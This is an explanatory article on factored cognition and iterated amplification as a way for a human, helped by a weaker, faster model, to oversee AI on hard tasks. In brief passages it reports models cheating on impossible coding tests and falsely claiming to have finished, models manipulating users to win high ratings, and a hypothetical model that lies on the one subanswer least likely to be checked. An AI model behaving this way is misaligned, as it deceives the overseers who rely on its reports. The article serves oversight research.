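# Factored cognition as an oversight proposal: a human working with a weaker, faster model

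## What is the proposal, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Factored cognition is a way of solving a hard problem by splitting the thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks, each of which requires little knowledge of the whole. In the oversight proposal, a person takes a question that is too hard to answer or judge unaided, breaks it into smaller questions, and gives these to a model that resembles the person but is slightly weaker and much faster. Proponents claim that the person and model together can outperform either one alone, and that their joint answers can then train or check a stronger model. The approach belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge without help.

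### The supervisor's problem

A model learns from a training signal, which is the set of labels, demonstrations or scores that define good work. The mathematics of machine learning usually takes this signal as given, but in practice it has to come from somewhere, as OpenAI noted in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). In the easiest cases, a short program can supply it, for example by counting the score in a game of Go or checking whether a list of numbers is in order. When no program can, people label images, steer a robot by remote control to demonstrate a task, or rate the model's attempts.

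Neither method works for some tasks. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call these tasks "beyond human scale" and give as examples setting economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such work well, or understand enough of the situation to judge whether a machine has done it well. Sometimes the results eventually show how good the work was. A city could build a transit system and see how it performs, but in Christiano and colleagues' example, each new data point takes ten years. Even on toy puzzles, ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples in their experiments.

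An obvious but unreliable solution is to train on a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and usually moves with the thing people want. Christiano and colleagues consider using the satisfaction that users report as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may well go together when neither is being optimised, but training optimises reported satisfaction very strongly. A system trained this way may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances, or to manipulate users into giving high ratings, if either is easier than benefiting them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The problem will probably grow as models improve, since a more capable learner can find more ways to raise the score without serving the goal.

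Human approval can become such a proxy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train a model on human approval of such work, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. As evidence that current models already cut corners, the paper cites developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those cases were easy to catch because the testers knew that no honest solution existed, which nobody would know on a task beyond human scale.

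Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who was then at OpenAI, described the dilemma of a supervisor who cannot follow an AI's reasoning in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that the supervisor cannot understand. The supervisor can approve the design and see what happens, or forbid it, but routinely forbidding such designs would permanently rule out a large part of what the AI could do. Factored cognition aims to provide a third option by giving the supervisor enough help to judge the design.

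### The setup

A person, H, receives a question and a time limit. H asks a model, A, subquestions, reads its answers, asks more if necessary, and gives a final answer before time runs out. Together, H and as many calls to A as the time allows form a single question-answerer, called the amplified system, or A⁺. In *Capability amplification*, the October 2016 post where Christiano set out the general problem, A runs in one second while A⁺ may take a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one answer from A⁺ could in principle draw on tens of thousands of answers from A, but H also needs time to read and think, which makes the limit much lower.

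Because A is similar to H, H knows roughly which questions A will understand and answer well, without trial and error. Similarity also makes A's errors easier to spot. Bowkis and colleagues warn of "alien mistakes", which reviewers overlook because they do not resemble human ones. In one of their examples, an agent writes a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, which alerts the model under test. An assistant that makes the same kinds of mistakes as H is less likely to make alien ones, but it will also share H's blind spots.

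A should be only slightly weaker than H, so that its subanswers are useful and H can still judge them. Given enough time, H could have reached each subanswer alone, so H can check any that look doubtful. H cannot check all of them, because then calling A would save no time.

Because the model is fast, H can call it many times in one sitting, and most of the gain probably has to come from this speed. When Christiano's post was republished on the forum LessWrong as *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented that access to a weaker model does not by itself make the problem any easier. If there were an efficient way to turn a weak model into a stronger one, one could start with a randomly initialized network and repeat the step until it solved the full problem. Shah was more interested in the other assumption, that H has lots of time and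 computation.

OpenAI also assumes that H can identify the smaller parts that make up a task and can do very small instances of it. In its example, the task is to defend a collection of servers and routers. A person can divide this into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, are ones a person can do directly.

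### Where the idea came from

Christiano published *Capability amplification* on 2 October 2016, having earlier called the same process "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification". He started from the problem that it is hard to say what a powerful AI system should do. A system that imitates people will not improve on their abilities, and one that takes the actions that look good to them will not improve on their judgement. A simple goal, such as minimising the chance that a bridge falls down, leaves out nearly everything else that people care about. Christiano suggested that, instead of defining good behaviour, one might define a procedure that takes any policy (a rule for turning inputs into outputs) and produces a better one. He thought this was the most plausible way to define the goals of powerful AI systems, but less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined and unlikely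 to be a good direction for machine learning researchers.

In slides from January 2017, Christiano presented the idea as a sequence of steps. An expert trains a weak agent, the two work together and think longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. Among the many problems still to solve, Christiano listed the requirement that the human, the agent and the extra time together "must outperform". This is the proposal's central claim, and it was still an assumption at this stage.

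In October 2018, a paper by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei named the proposal iterated amplification and reported the first machine learning experiments with it, on five toy problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. A hand-coded program replaced H, so the experiments tested the training loop, in which A learns to reproduce the answers of A⁺ and then serves as H's next assistant. The paper acknowledges that they could not test whether people can split real problems usefully. When OpenAI announced the work on 22 October, it described the idea as being in its very early stages.

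Ought, a non-profit organisation that was presenting its factored cognition project by May 2018, took up the question about people. It wanted to use machine learning for deliberation, so it needed thinking in a form that a model could learn from. The only concrete way it knew to get this was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts, which meant breaking deliberation into many small tasks. Its early tools, Mosaic and Patchwork, were applications for splitting questions into subquestions. By September 2022 it was releasing a library and a tutorial for writing programs that chain calls to language models.

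Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the subject with a thought experiment about the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. You could look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but you probably couldn't learn enough to answer a question about a field of physics you had never heard of. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each as capable and motivated as you are. Each copy has only 15 minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that you see its answer immediately. You could then get up to 25 hours of work done in a quarter of an hour. Ought calls this a one-step amplification, then asks what would happen if every copy had 100 assistants too, and so on. The limit of that process is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

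Ought's story is the favourable case because the copies are as capable as you are. Delegating to them doesn't lower the quality of the work, so any shortfall must come from splitting it among people who each have at most 15 minutes to understand anything. Christiano's version gives H a "slightly weaker" model, so each delegated answer may be a little worse than H's own would have been, and H has to make up for the loss through the number of calls.

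### Two meanings of "weaker"

In Christiano's post, the task is to build a good A⁺, the amplified system, starting from a slightly weaker A. "Slightly weaker" here means weaker than the amplified system, not weaker than the person. The literature uses "weaker" for both comparisons, and the two change differently over time.

The relative ability of A and H changes during training. In the 2018 paper's scheme, A starts out answering at random, so H gets incoherent or useless subanswers and has to do the work alone. As training proceeds, A becomes comparable to H and may become far more capable. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that by the end of training the human's role would be minimal, with several copies of the current AI acting as the overseer. A is therefore slightly weaker than H for only part of training.

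A⁺, the human with AI assistants, is supposed to stay smarter than A, the AI in training, throughout the process. A learns by imitating A⁺, and would gain nothing from imitating an equal. In the same interview, Christiano said he hoped A⁺ would always be smarter. In the toy experiments of Christiano and colleagues, A was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating, but a correct way to split up the problems was known in advance.

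Recent papers often describe the supervisor as the weaker party. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to less capable systems overseeing more capable ones. The title of the 2018 paper already used "weak experts" for those who do the supervising. If A is stronger than H, H can no longer check a subanswer by working it out alone, so one of the three properties in the original setup no longer holds. A⁺ may still be better than A, but showing this would require a different argument.

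### Why it seemed a route to scalable oversight

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) were concerned with systems that might outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Factored cognition can help with both, because a fast assistant saves the supervisor time and splitting a question may make it easy enough for the supervisor to judge. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) list iterated amplification among the proposed mechanisms. They argue that the need has become more pressing because the human supervisor is fast becoming the weak link as outputs grow longer and more complex.

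The proposal was distinctive because it needs no external measure of success. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, also improved by using a slow search to find better moves than its network would have chosen at once, and then training the network on the results. But that training ultimately depended on the rules of the game, which determine who has won. No such rule exists for a question about transit policy. Christiano and colleagues write that the objective is instead "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies" of the model. Suppose H asks A for the costs of two designs, the number of passengers each would carry, and the groups of residents each would serve badly. When H then decides that a saving in cost does not justify leaving one district without a service, H is making a value judgement, and an A that learns to reproduce the final answers can learn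 that judgement along with the facts. Nobody has to write down the goal, and there is no proxy score for the model to exploit.

The main alternative at the time was inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from how they behave. To go beyond human performance, it needs a model of human cognition accurate enough to predict what people would prefer if they had fewer cognitive limitations. Christiano and colleagues object that such a model would be extremely complex, and that no data could identify the right one because nobody observes people's true preferences. Amplification avoids this inference by having people do the reasoning in small pieces.

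If the goal exists only in how H splits tasks and combines answers, nothing outside the procedure will reveal that H has combined them badly. The proposal is also hard to test, because it is meant for tasks with no answer key, whereas the 2018 experiments used puzzles that have one. Bowkis and colleagues also identify combining answers as an open problem. They count decomposition into easier subtasks among the ways to improve the training signal, but doubt that existing protocols will work, because these have no good method for adding up pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. Subanswers that all come from one model are likely to have correlated errors, so ten that agree may all repeat the same mistake.

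The method also raises capabilities by design, since it turns A into a stronger A⁺ and then trains a new model to match it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cautions that scalable oversight techniques are not useful only for safety, and could help to develop systems beyond what people can reliably monitor. So far the concern is largely hypothetical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that there is no documented case of a frontier AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

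## How does the human use the model to answer a harder question?

H reads the question, asks A a smaller one, reads the subanswer, and then chooses the next subquestion. At the end, H combines the subanswers. Because H doesn't have to write out every subquestion at the start, H can reword a subquestion if the subanswer is vague, or drop a planned one if a subanswer makes it pointless.

Each of H's calls goes to an independent copy of A, which receives the subquestion but not the original question or the other copies' answers. H therefore has to write subquestions that make sense on their own. In "How much of it will dissolve?", for example, H would have to replace "it" with the name of the substance, because the copy has no earlier conversation to refer to.

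### The record of a session

Christiano and colleagues store each session as a transcript:

(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

Q is the original question, Q₁ to Qₖ are the subquestions, and A₁ to Aₖ are the subanswers. The plain A at the end is H's final answer, not the model. The number of rounds, k, is fixed in advance. In the experiments, each final answer took 3 to 10 calls to the model.

H, the human, wrote the subquestions and the final answer, while the model wrote the subanswers. The transcript keeps these separate, so a reader who finds a mistake in the final answer can trace it to a bad subanswer, a missing subquestion or a bad combination of subanswers. In the training loop, a second model can learn to imitate H's choices from the same transcript.

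The transcript does not contain H's reasons. If H ignores A₃ because it looks wrong, a reader can see only that the final answer conflicts with it. Ought partly filled this gap in its own design, where a person working on a question can ask a subquestion, reply, or edit a scratchpad of intermediate results and ideas.

### Salt or sugar

Christiano illustrates the procedure with the question of whether table salt or table sugar is more water-soluble, and a time limit of twenty seconds. If H asks A directly, H gets the reply "I don't know."

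The human first asks the model how to quantify water-solubility, and the model answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The human then asks how much table salt will dissolve in a litre of water, and how much sugar. The model answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The human divides 2,000 grams by 360 grams, gets about 5.6, and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

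A supplied a definition and two figures, both close to the standard values at room temperature. H saw that the comparison needed a single measure, applied it to the same quantity of water both times, converted kilograms to grams, did the division, and recognised that three subanswers were enough. A could provide all three subanswers separately but could not combine them when asked the whole question. H might have found the same figures in a reference book, though probably not within twenty seconds. If each call takes one second, the three calls leave H seventeen seconds to think.

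The answer to the opening subquestion can reverse H's conclusion. Chemists also measure solubility in moles, a unit based on the number of particles rather than their weight. A mole of salt weighs about 58 grams and a mole of table sugar about 342 grams, so a litre of water dissolves about 6.2 moles of salt but only 5.8 moles of sugar. If A had answered the opening subquestion in terms of moles, H would have concluded from the same two weights that salt is slightly more soluble, and every subanswer would still have been correct. Someone making syrup wants the comparison by weight, while a chemist might want it in moles, and the copy of A that explained how to measure solubility could not know who was asking.

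### What a fast model buys

The number of exchanges that H can fit into one sitting is

n = T / (h + a)

where T is the length of the sitting, h is the time H spends on each exchange writing the subquestion and reading the subanswer, and a is the time A takes to answer. Suppose that H has 15 minutes and that each exchange takes 30 seconds in all. H then gets 30 exchanges. If each answer took 15 minutes, as it might if H were consulting another person with the same time limit, H would get one answer and have no time left to read it.

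| Length of sitting | Time per exchange | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 30 seconds | 30 |
| One day | 30 seconds | 2,880 |
| One day | 1 second | 86,400 |

The last row is the ceiling under Christiano's assumptions, and it leaves H no time to read or think.

A faster model helps little once the human takes up most of the time in each exchange. If the human uses 29 of the 30 seconds, a model that answered instantly would raise the total for a 15-minute sitting from 30 exchanges to 31. To use many more model calls than that, the human has to let most of them happen without reading the results.

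The calls can still be useful when they have to happen one after another. Christiano and colleagues point out that many tasks are hard to divide among people working at the same time, which is a serious obstacle for a human team. Copies of a fast model can work in sequence instead, so H can use the tenth subanswer to choose the eleventh subquestion and still finish within a quarter of an hour.

### Notes for the next worker

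Some tasks need more thought than one person can fit into a sitting. The simplest remedy is to let another worker continue from the first one's notes. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, H stands for a human worker who has 15 minutes, and f(x, n) stands for a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to such workers. With three workers who pass notes, the procedure is

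f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The first worker receives the task, a blank starting note, and the number 2, which is how many calls remain. That worker's notes go to a second worker, who has one call remaining, and the second worker's notes go to a third, who sees a zero and knows to answer. Thirty workers in a row could put seven and a half hours into a task without anyone spending more than 15 minutes on it.

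Christiano describes a version with two copies of a model. One copy reads the input and writes a hint, and the other reads both the input and the hint before it acts. The pair has twice as long to think as a single copy, and he expects even a mediocre hint to be better than none.

The notes can't grow very long, because each worker has only 15 minutes to both read them and make progress. Anything a worker understood but didn't write down is lost. This matters little for a list of figures, but it could matter a lot for a proof, where a worker may have a sense of which approaches are promising that would take more than 15 minutes to explain.

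### Splitting the subquestions again

Passing notes extends the time available, but every worker still has to deal with the whole task. If workers can also hand out subquestions, and the recipients can do the same, each person needs to handle only a small part. Ought illustrates this recursion with the question "What is 351 × 5019?"

The worker at the top asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. The worker can do the remaining part, 1 × 5019, without help. The worker then asks for the sum of 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, gets 1,761,669, and returns that as the answer.

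A different worker answers each subquestion and can split it further. A worker who receives 300 × 5019 might ask for 3 × 5019, get 15,057, and add two zeros, without ever seeing the number 351. If workers keep splitting, the smallest subquestions involve only single digits.

The number of questions grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. If every worker asks three subquestions and the splitting goes ten levels deep, there are 59,049 questions at the bottom, although the person at the top still reads only three answers. The whole tree needs 88,573 workers, who would work about 22,000 hours in total at 15 minutes each. The proposal therefore needs a fast model in place of the workers, and eventually one that has learned to give the tree's answers without building the tree.

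Recursion also creates a timing problem. If the person at the top has 15 minutes and subanswers take real time, the whole tree has to finish within those 15 minutes, which defeats the purpose of delegating. Ought considers stopping the clock while H waits, but this would give H extra time to think, and the strict limit on each person's time is one of the project's main constraints. H could instead write a simple program in advance to combine the answers, but then H couldn't react to them. Ought prefers to stop the clock and have a new worker take over after each subanswer arrives. The new worker knows only what is on the page, so notes become necessary again.

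Recent language-model systems use the same structure with a model in H's place. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), a single model has two commands, "call" and "return". When the model issues a call, its text pauses and a fresh copy starts with only the subquestion. When that copy returns, the system deletes the copy's working and adds only its answer to the paused text. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same arrangement, in which the running copy reads only its own part of the work.

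This isolation keeps each copy's reading short, but it also removes information that might have helped. In the basic version of Yang and colleagues, the parent copy that asked the subquestion keeps only the answer, not the subquestion's wording. In one variant it keeps both, and in another every copy can read the original problem. If the original problem in the solubility example had mentioned syrup, a copy with access to it could have chosen weight over moles. But giving every copy the original problem also gives it more to read, which becomes impractical when the problem is long.

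### Pointers to material too large to read

Splitting a question doesn't help if nobody can read the material it is about. Ought gives the example of asking why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car, where the subquestion would have to contain the novel. An answer can also be too long to pass back, such as when the human asks for a long essay.

A worker can pass on material as a pointer, a short label that the next worker can open if necessary. The next worker sees "What is #1 × #2?" instead of "What is 300 × 5019?" and can open either label to see its number. That worker can also pass a label on unopened, for instance by asking whether #1 is equal to 1. For a book, Ought uses a chain of labels. Opening #1 shows the first sentence and a label #2 for everything after it, opening #2 shows the next sentence and a label #3, and so on. A worker can then begin to summarise a novel without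 being given the whole text.

Pointers also save work, because a worker's decision can't depend on the contents of a pointer they haven't opened. To find the length of a list, for example, a worker asks whether the list is empty and, if it isn't, asks for the length of the rest and adds one. These steps are the same whatever the list contains, so the system can store the worker's decisions and reuse them for other lists.

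Christiano and colleagues apply the idea to a question about the largest risks of carrying out a design described in a hundred-page document. Answering the question requires understanding the whole document, but splitting the question into parts may not. H could look at a few short passages and ask about the risks in each part of the design. The hope is that further subquestions would depend on less and less of the document, until each needed only an isolated fact. This assumes that H can guess where the important passages are, and a risk that arises from combining, say, page 12 with page 80 might be hard to find this way.

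Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't shorten what a copy has to read. If the answer is somewhere in a long text, a copy needs a way to find the passage before splitting can help.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the user's text outside the model and gives the model only the text's length, its opening and a way to access parts of it. The model then writes short programs that extract passages and send them to other copies of itself or to a different model. In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the programs and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the subquestions, so the assistant was weaker than the model that used it.

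Zhang and colleagues also tested the system without subquestions, which separates the effect of pointers from the effect of splitting. On questions about a collection of 1,000 documents, which was too large for GPT-5 to take in, the model scored zero by itself, 88% with a pointer to the collection, and 91% with subquestions added. Another test used a shorter text that GPT-5 could take in, but required it to classify nearly every line and combine the results. GPT-5 scored 44 by itself, 36 with a pointer alone, and 56 with both a pointer and subquestions. Pointers were enough when the difficulty was finding a few relevant passages, but the gain came from splitting the work when nearly every line mattered.

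The programs also get around the limit on H's reading time. A short loop can send a thousand passages to a thousand copies of a model and count the "yes" answers, so whoever wrote the loop reads only the count. Christiano had already included this in the most general version of the 2016 scheme, where the copies share a large external memory and any of them can run a program on it.

### Budgets

If every worker can ask subquestions, the tree of questions can grow forever. The unlimited version, HCH, is a useful ideal, but nobody can run it. Ought therefore gives each question a budget of calls. A worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of the remaining budget can be used to answer it, and when the answer comes back, the system deducts the calls actually used.

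Suppose a worker asked to compute 351 × 5019 has a budget of 20 calls and allows up to 8 of them for 300 × 5019. If that part uses only 5, the first worker has 15 left for everything else. A worker who runs out has to reply with whatever they have, even if it is only a request for more calls.

A budget requires H to judge how difficult a subquestion is before seeing the answer. This is easy for multiplication, where longer numbers take more steps. It is much harder for a question like whether a design has serious risks, because the search might end after one call or continue through hundreds without finding any.

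H can use part of the budget to decide how to split the question. In one of Ought's examples, the question is how many US dimes it would take to fill a bathtub. The worker looks up the volume of a dime, 0.34 cubic centimetres, and then asks for a few different ways to approach the task. The worker gets back a pointer to a list of five approaches and asks other copies to try each one. Ought considers such questions essential for very hard problems, because a person's first idea of how to divide a problem may be poor. A larger budget for the question about approaches could change the whole plan.

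### Going back to an answer

In the schemes so far, an answer is final once a worker has sent it. If someone near the bottom later thinks of a better estimate, there is no way to use it. Ought suggests keeping every question open. Each one starts with the answer "I don't know", and workers return to it repeatedly to make small improvements. When an answer changes, the system marks the question above it as out of date so that another worker will revisit it. Each worker sees only one question at a time, so an algorithm has to choose which question most needs attention. Ought doesn't know how budgets should work when any answer can be revised.

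Ought also proposes a command that gives a worker a pointer to the entire tree of questions and answers. The worker can then ask other workers about the tree, such as where most of the budget went. This is meant to catch failures that no individual worker can notice, where every step looks sensible but the whole has gone wrong. However, the tree may be too large for one person to read, so the workers have to split up the job of checking it too.

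### When combining the answers takes a value judgement

In the solubility and multiplication examples, H combines the subanswers by arithmetic, and anyone using the same method would get the same result. That isn't true of the choice between two transit designs, which Christiano and colleagues break down in detail.

H might begin by asking A to compare the usefulness of the designs, compare their total costs, and look for risks in each. These questions are still large, so they are broken down further. Usefulness depends on how many people are likely to travel, how often the service will fail, how long passengers will wait, and which groups of residents each design serves well or badly. Cost includes construction, maintenance, disruption during the building work, and the effect on the landscape. Many of the questions at the next level are factual. For example, A can estimate the cost of construction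 by finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs.

Other questions have no factual answer. One subquestion about cost is how to weigh money spent now against money spent later. Christiano and colleagues divide it into three parts: the interest rate on borrowing, the return the city could earn by using the money elsewhere, and the city's own preference between present and future. A can look up or estimate the interest rate and the return, but the preference is a value judgement that research can't settle.

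The discount rate H chooses can change which design is cheaper. Suppose a bus scheme costs $1 billion to build and $50 million a year to maintain, a tram scheme costs $1.4 billion to build and $20 million a year to maintain, and both last 30 years. If H discounts future spending at 3% a year, the bus scheme costs $1.98 billion in today's money and the tram scheme $1.79 billion, so the trams are cheaper. At 8%, the bus scheme costs $1.56 billion and the tram scheme $1.63 billion, so the buses are cheaper. Two people who accept all of A's estimates could therefore still recommend different designs because they use different discount rates.

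Besides considering cost, H has to decide how much a shorter wait is worth, whether a small chance of a serious failure is acceptable, and whether a benefit to many commuters outweighs a loss to a few people with no other way to travel. Value judgements also affect which subquestions H asks. If H never asks how each design would serve people who work at night, no subanswer will cover their interests, and H won't be able to weigh them.

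Christiano and colleagues expect that A will eventually learn these judgements and help to combine the considerations too. But the transcript may not show what the judgements were. If H applied the 8% rate without stating it in a subquestion or the final answer, a reader would see all the cost estimates and the recommendation for buses, but not the assumption that led to it.

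## When can the pair do better than the human or the model alone?

The human can follow the procedure correctly and still give a worse answer than either the human or the model would have given alone. For example, the human might use up the available time writing subquestions, or combine nine good subanswers with one bad one. Whether the pair does better depends on how often the model is right and how much of the human's time each exchange takes. It also depends on which of the two the pair is compared with, because a pair can easily outperform the model and still do worse than the human.

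### What "better" means

Christiano considers A⁺ at least as good as A if we are at least as happy with A⁺ in every situation we think might arise in practice. Amplification should produce an A⁺ that meets this standard and is better than A in at least one situation, for instance by answering questions that A could not. The definition ignores the resources used, so A⁺ can count as better however much longer it takes.

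A⁺ fails this demanding standard if it does worse than A on even one kind of question. Suppose that A correctly answers 80% of questions about transit designs, whether they concern costs or risks. A⁺ gets 95% of the cost questions right but only 70% of the risk questions, perhaps because H loses sight of how the parts of a design interact. Neither is better in Christiano's sense. Rohin Shah commented on the post that the definition sounds like a partial order, an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked.

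Another commenter, Hoagy, suggested averaging over the situations that people expect to arise, but acknowledged that this is a much weaker requirement. If nine in ten questions are about costs, A⁺ scores 92.5% on average and A scores 80%, even though A⁺ is worse than A at finding risks. Averages are easier to measure, and researchers usually report them, but an overseer may care most about rare questions, which have little effect on an average.

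A model that gives better answers isn't necessarily a better assistant. Chris_Leong pointed out in a comment on the same post that a worse policy may amplify better than a good one. For example, the human might get more use out of a model that knows slightly less but admits when it is unsure.

### Beating the model

The human, H, can match the model, A, by passing on the whole question and returning A's answer. To do better than A, H only needs subanswers that help at all, even if splitting the question is wasteful. Christiano and colleagues write that if ten agents working together perform "10% better" than one, their answers are still useful for training. H doesn't have to write the final answer. A last copy of A could read the subanswers and answer the original question, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it would outperform a copy that hadn't seen them.

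Their argument assumes that extra information doesn't make A's answers worse. This is true of an ideal reasoner who knows how much to trust each subanswer, but a wrong subanswer can turn a real model's right answer into a wrong one. Suppose A alone answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the subanswers correct 15 of its 40 mistakes and spoil 5 of its 60 right answers, the score rises to 70. If they correct 5 and spoil 15, it falls to 50. So the subanswers "help at all" only if they correct more answers than they spoil.

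Early in training, the model still answers at random, so the human can do better by ignoring it. If the pair outperforms the model at this stage, that is no evidence that splitting questions into subquestions works.

### Beating the human

It is harder to outperform H working alone for the same length of time. Each subanswer has to save H more effort than it costs to ask for it and check it:

s > h + a + qc

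Here s is the time H would need to find the subanswer alone, h is the time H spends writing the subquestion and reading the reply, and a is the time A takes to answer. H checks a fraction q of the subanswers, and each check takes time c.

Suppose H would need five minutes to find a construction cost alone, and an exchange with A takes 30 seconds. If H checks one subanswer in ten by working it out from scratch, each subquestion takes one minute on average, so H could cover fifteen in a 15-minute sitting instead of three. If H checks every subanswer this way, each one takes five and a half minutes, longer than H would need alone. H also loses time by asking A anything that H could work out in 20 seconds.

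Checking an answer can be faster than finding it. If A claims that a large number is the product of two others, H can multiply them in a minute, even if finding them would have taken all day. H can check every subanswer of this kind and still save time. A forecast of passenger numbers has no comparable shortcut, so H must either trust it or repeat much of the work.

The formula also leaves out differences in quality. If A's cost estimates are a little worse than H's, covering fifteen subquestions instead of three has to make up for that. It probably will if the final answer depends on all fifteen, but it may not if three of them matter far more than the rest.

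Researchers call it complementarity when a human and a model together are more accurate than the better of the two alone. The human can always ignore the model or copy its answer, but has to know which of them to trust on each question. If the human follows the model on questions it gets wrong and ignores it on those it gets right, the pair can do worse than either would alone. Only experiments can show whether real teams achieve complementarity.

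### The contribution of time

A⁺ may have a day to answer a question that A answers in a second, so it could improve on A without A's help. This is why Shah considered the extra time and computation more important than access to a weaker policy. He made an exception for a starting policy that is already much stronger, such as a human who reads short inputs and works briefly.

Christiano's post illustrates this with an extreme case. He starts from an empty policy, ∅, which does nothing. Amplifying it gives ∅⁺, which is H working from scratch for a day. Amplifying again gives H a day with ∅⁺ as an assistant, but ∅⁺ is only H's work, so the result still consists entirely of H's thinking. In this idealised account, A contributes no ability of its own and only fits more human thinking into H's day.

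Shah was fairly optimistic that a human who thought for long enough could reach what we would now call superhuman performance. But he said amplification requires a stronger assumption, because the thinking has to happen in a particular structured way. One person who spends ten years on a problem can build up an understanding of it, whereas thousands of people who spend a day each may put in as many hours but can only pass on what they manage to write down.

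Language models don't fit this account perfectly, because they learn from text by very many people. A may therefore be worse than H at judging a transit design but better at recalling what similar projects cost. The pair gains from A's knowledge as well as from the extra time. However, H could not have worked out those costs alone, so they are harder to check.

### What has to be true

For the pair to do better, the question must split into easier ones. H gains nothing by replacing "Which design is better?" with "Which design would an ideal expert choose?", since A would have to answer the original question to answer the new one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole. Their five toy tasks have known splits, but following those splits all the way down was not an efficient way to solve them.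 An inefficient split can still help, but if a question has no useful split, H has nothing to ask A. People disagree about how many important questions are like this.

A must be reliable on the smaller questions. Ought points out that a wrong answer in the middle of a tree can spoil the final answer if the workers who use it aren't careful enough. The 2018 experiments gave H some protection from this, because when H asked for a basic fact about a puzzle, such as whether two points in a network were directly linked, the system supplied the correct answer instead of calling A. H would have no such guarantee about the facts of a transit system.

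The human must be able to split the question into subquestions and combine the answers. Ten correct subanswers will still give the wrong total cost if the human forgot to ask about replacing the vehicles after 15 years. Ought adds that workers may do too much of a task themselves, or fail to communicate how much others can rely on their results. A worker who delegates most of a task is responsible for less of it, but still has to delegate well. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-coded program made all these choices correctly.

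Calls to the model must be fast, or H will lose time on every exchange. They must also be cheap, because the simplest remedy for an unreliable model is to ask it the same question several times.

Finally, A must be trying to answer the question that H asked. Otherwise it may make errors on purpose. A model that favoured one design could answer nine subquestions accurately and give a false answer to the one that H was least likely to check. H would then choose the wrong design even though 90% of the subanswers were right.

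### How errors add up

Suppose that H needs ten figures to work out what a transit system will cost, and that A gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one figure doesn't make a mistake in another more likely, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If A alone would get the total right 40% of the time and H alone 70%, the pair does better than A and worse than H. For the pair to reach 90%, A would have to get each figure right about 99% of the time. If there were a hundred figures and A got each one right 95% of the time, all of them would be right only 0.6% of the time. Ought argues that reliability has to increase along with capability because every extra call is another chance for an error.

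These figures change if the errors are not independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, derives limits that hold however the errors are related. For ten steps that are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is between 50% and 95%. It is 50% if no two mistakes ever occur in the same session, and 95% if A's mistakes all occur together, as they might if A sometimes misread the design and got every figure wrong.

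The 60% figure also depends on the assumption that any wrong subanswer makes the final answer wrong. This assumption is reasonable for a chain of deductions, where each step depends on the last. It is too pessimistic if H only wants to know which of two designs is cheaper, because an error of $10 million can't reverse a difference of $200 million.

Christiano and colleagues observed a small version of this effect. In one of their tasks, A had to say where an item would end up after many repeats of the same shuffle. To answer for 32 repeats, H asked where the item would be after 16, and then where an item in that position would be after 16 more. Both subanswers had to be right, so A⁺ was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than A at the level below. The drop was small because A had become very accurate at the easier levels.

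### Asking more than once

H can reduce errors by asking three copies of A for each figure and taking the answer that at least two of them give. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993

The chance that all ten figures are right then rises from 60% to about 93%, but this takes thirty calls instead of ten. With five attempts per figure, the chance is about 99%.

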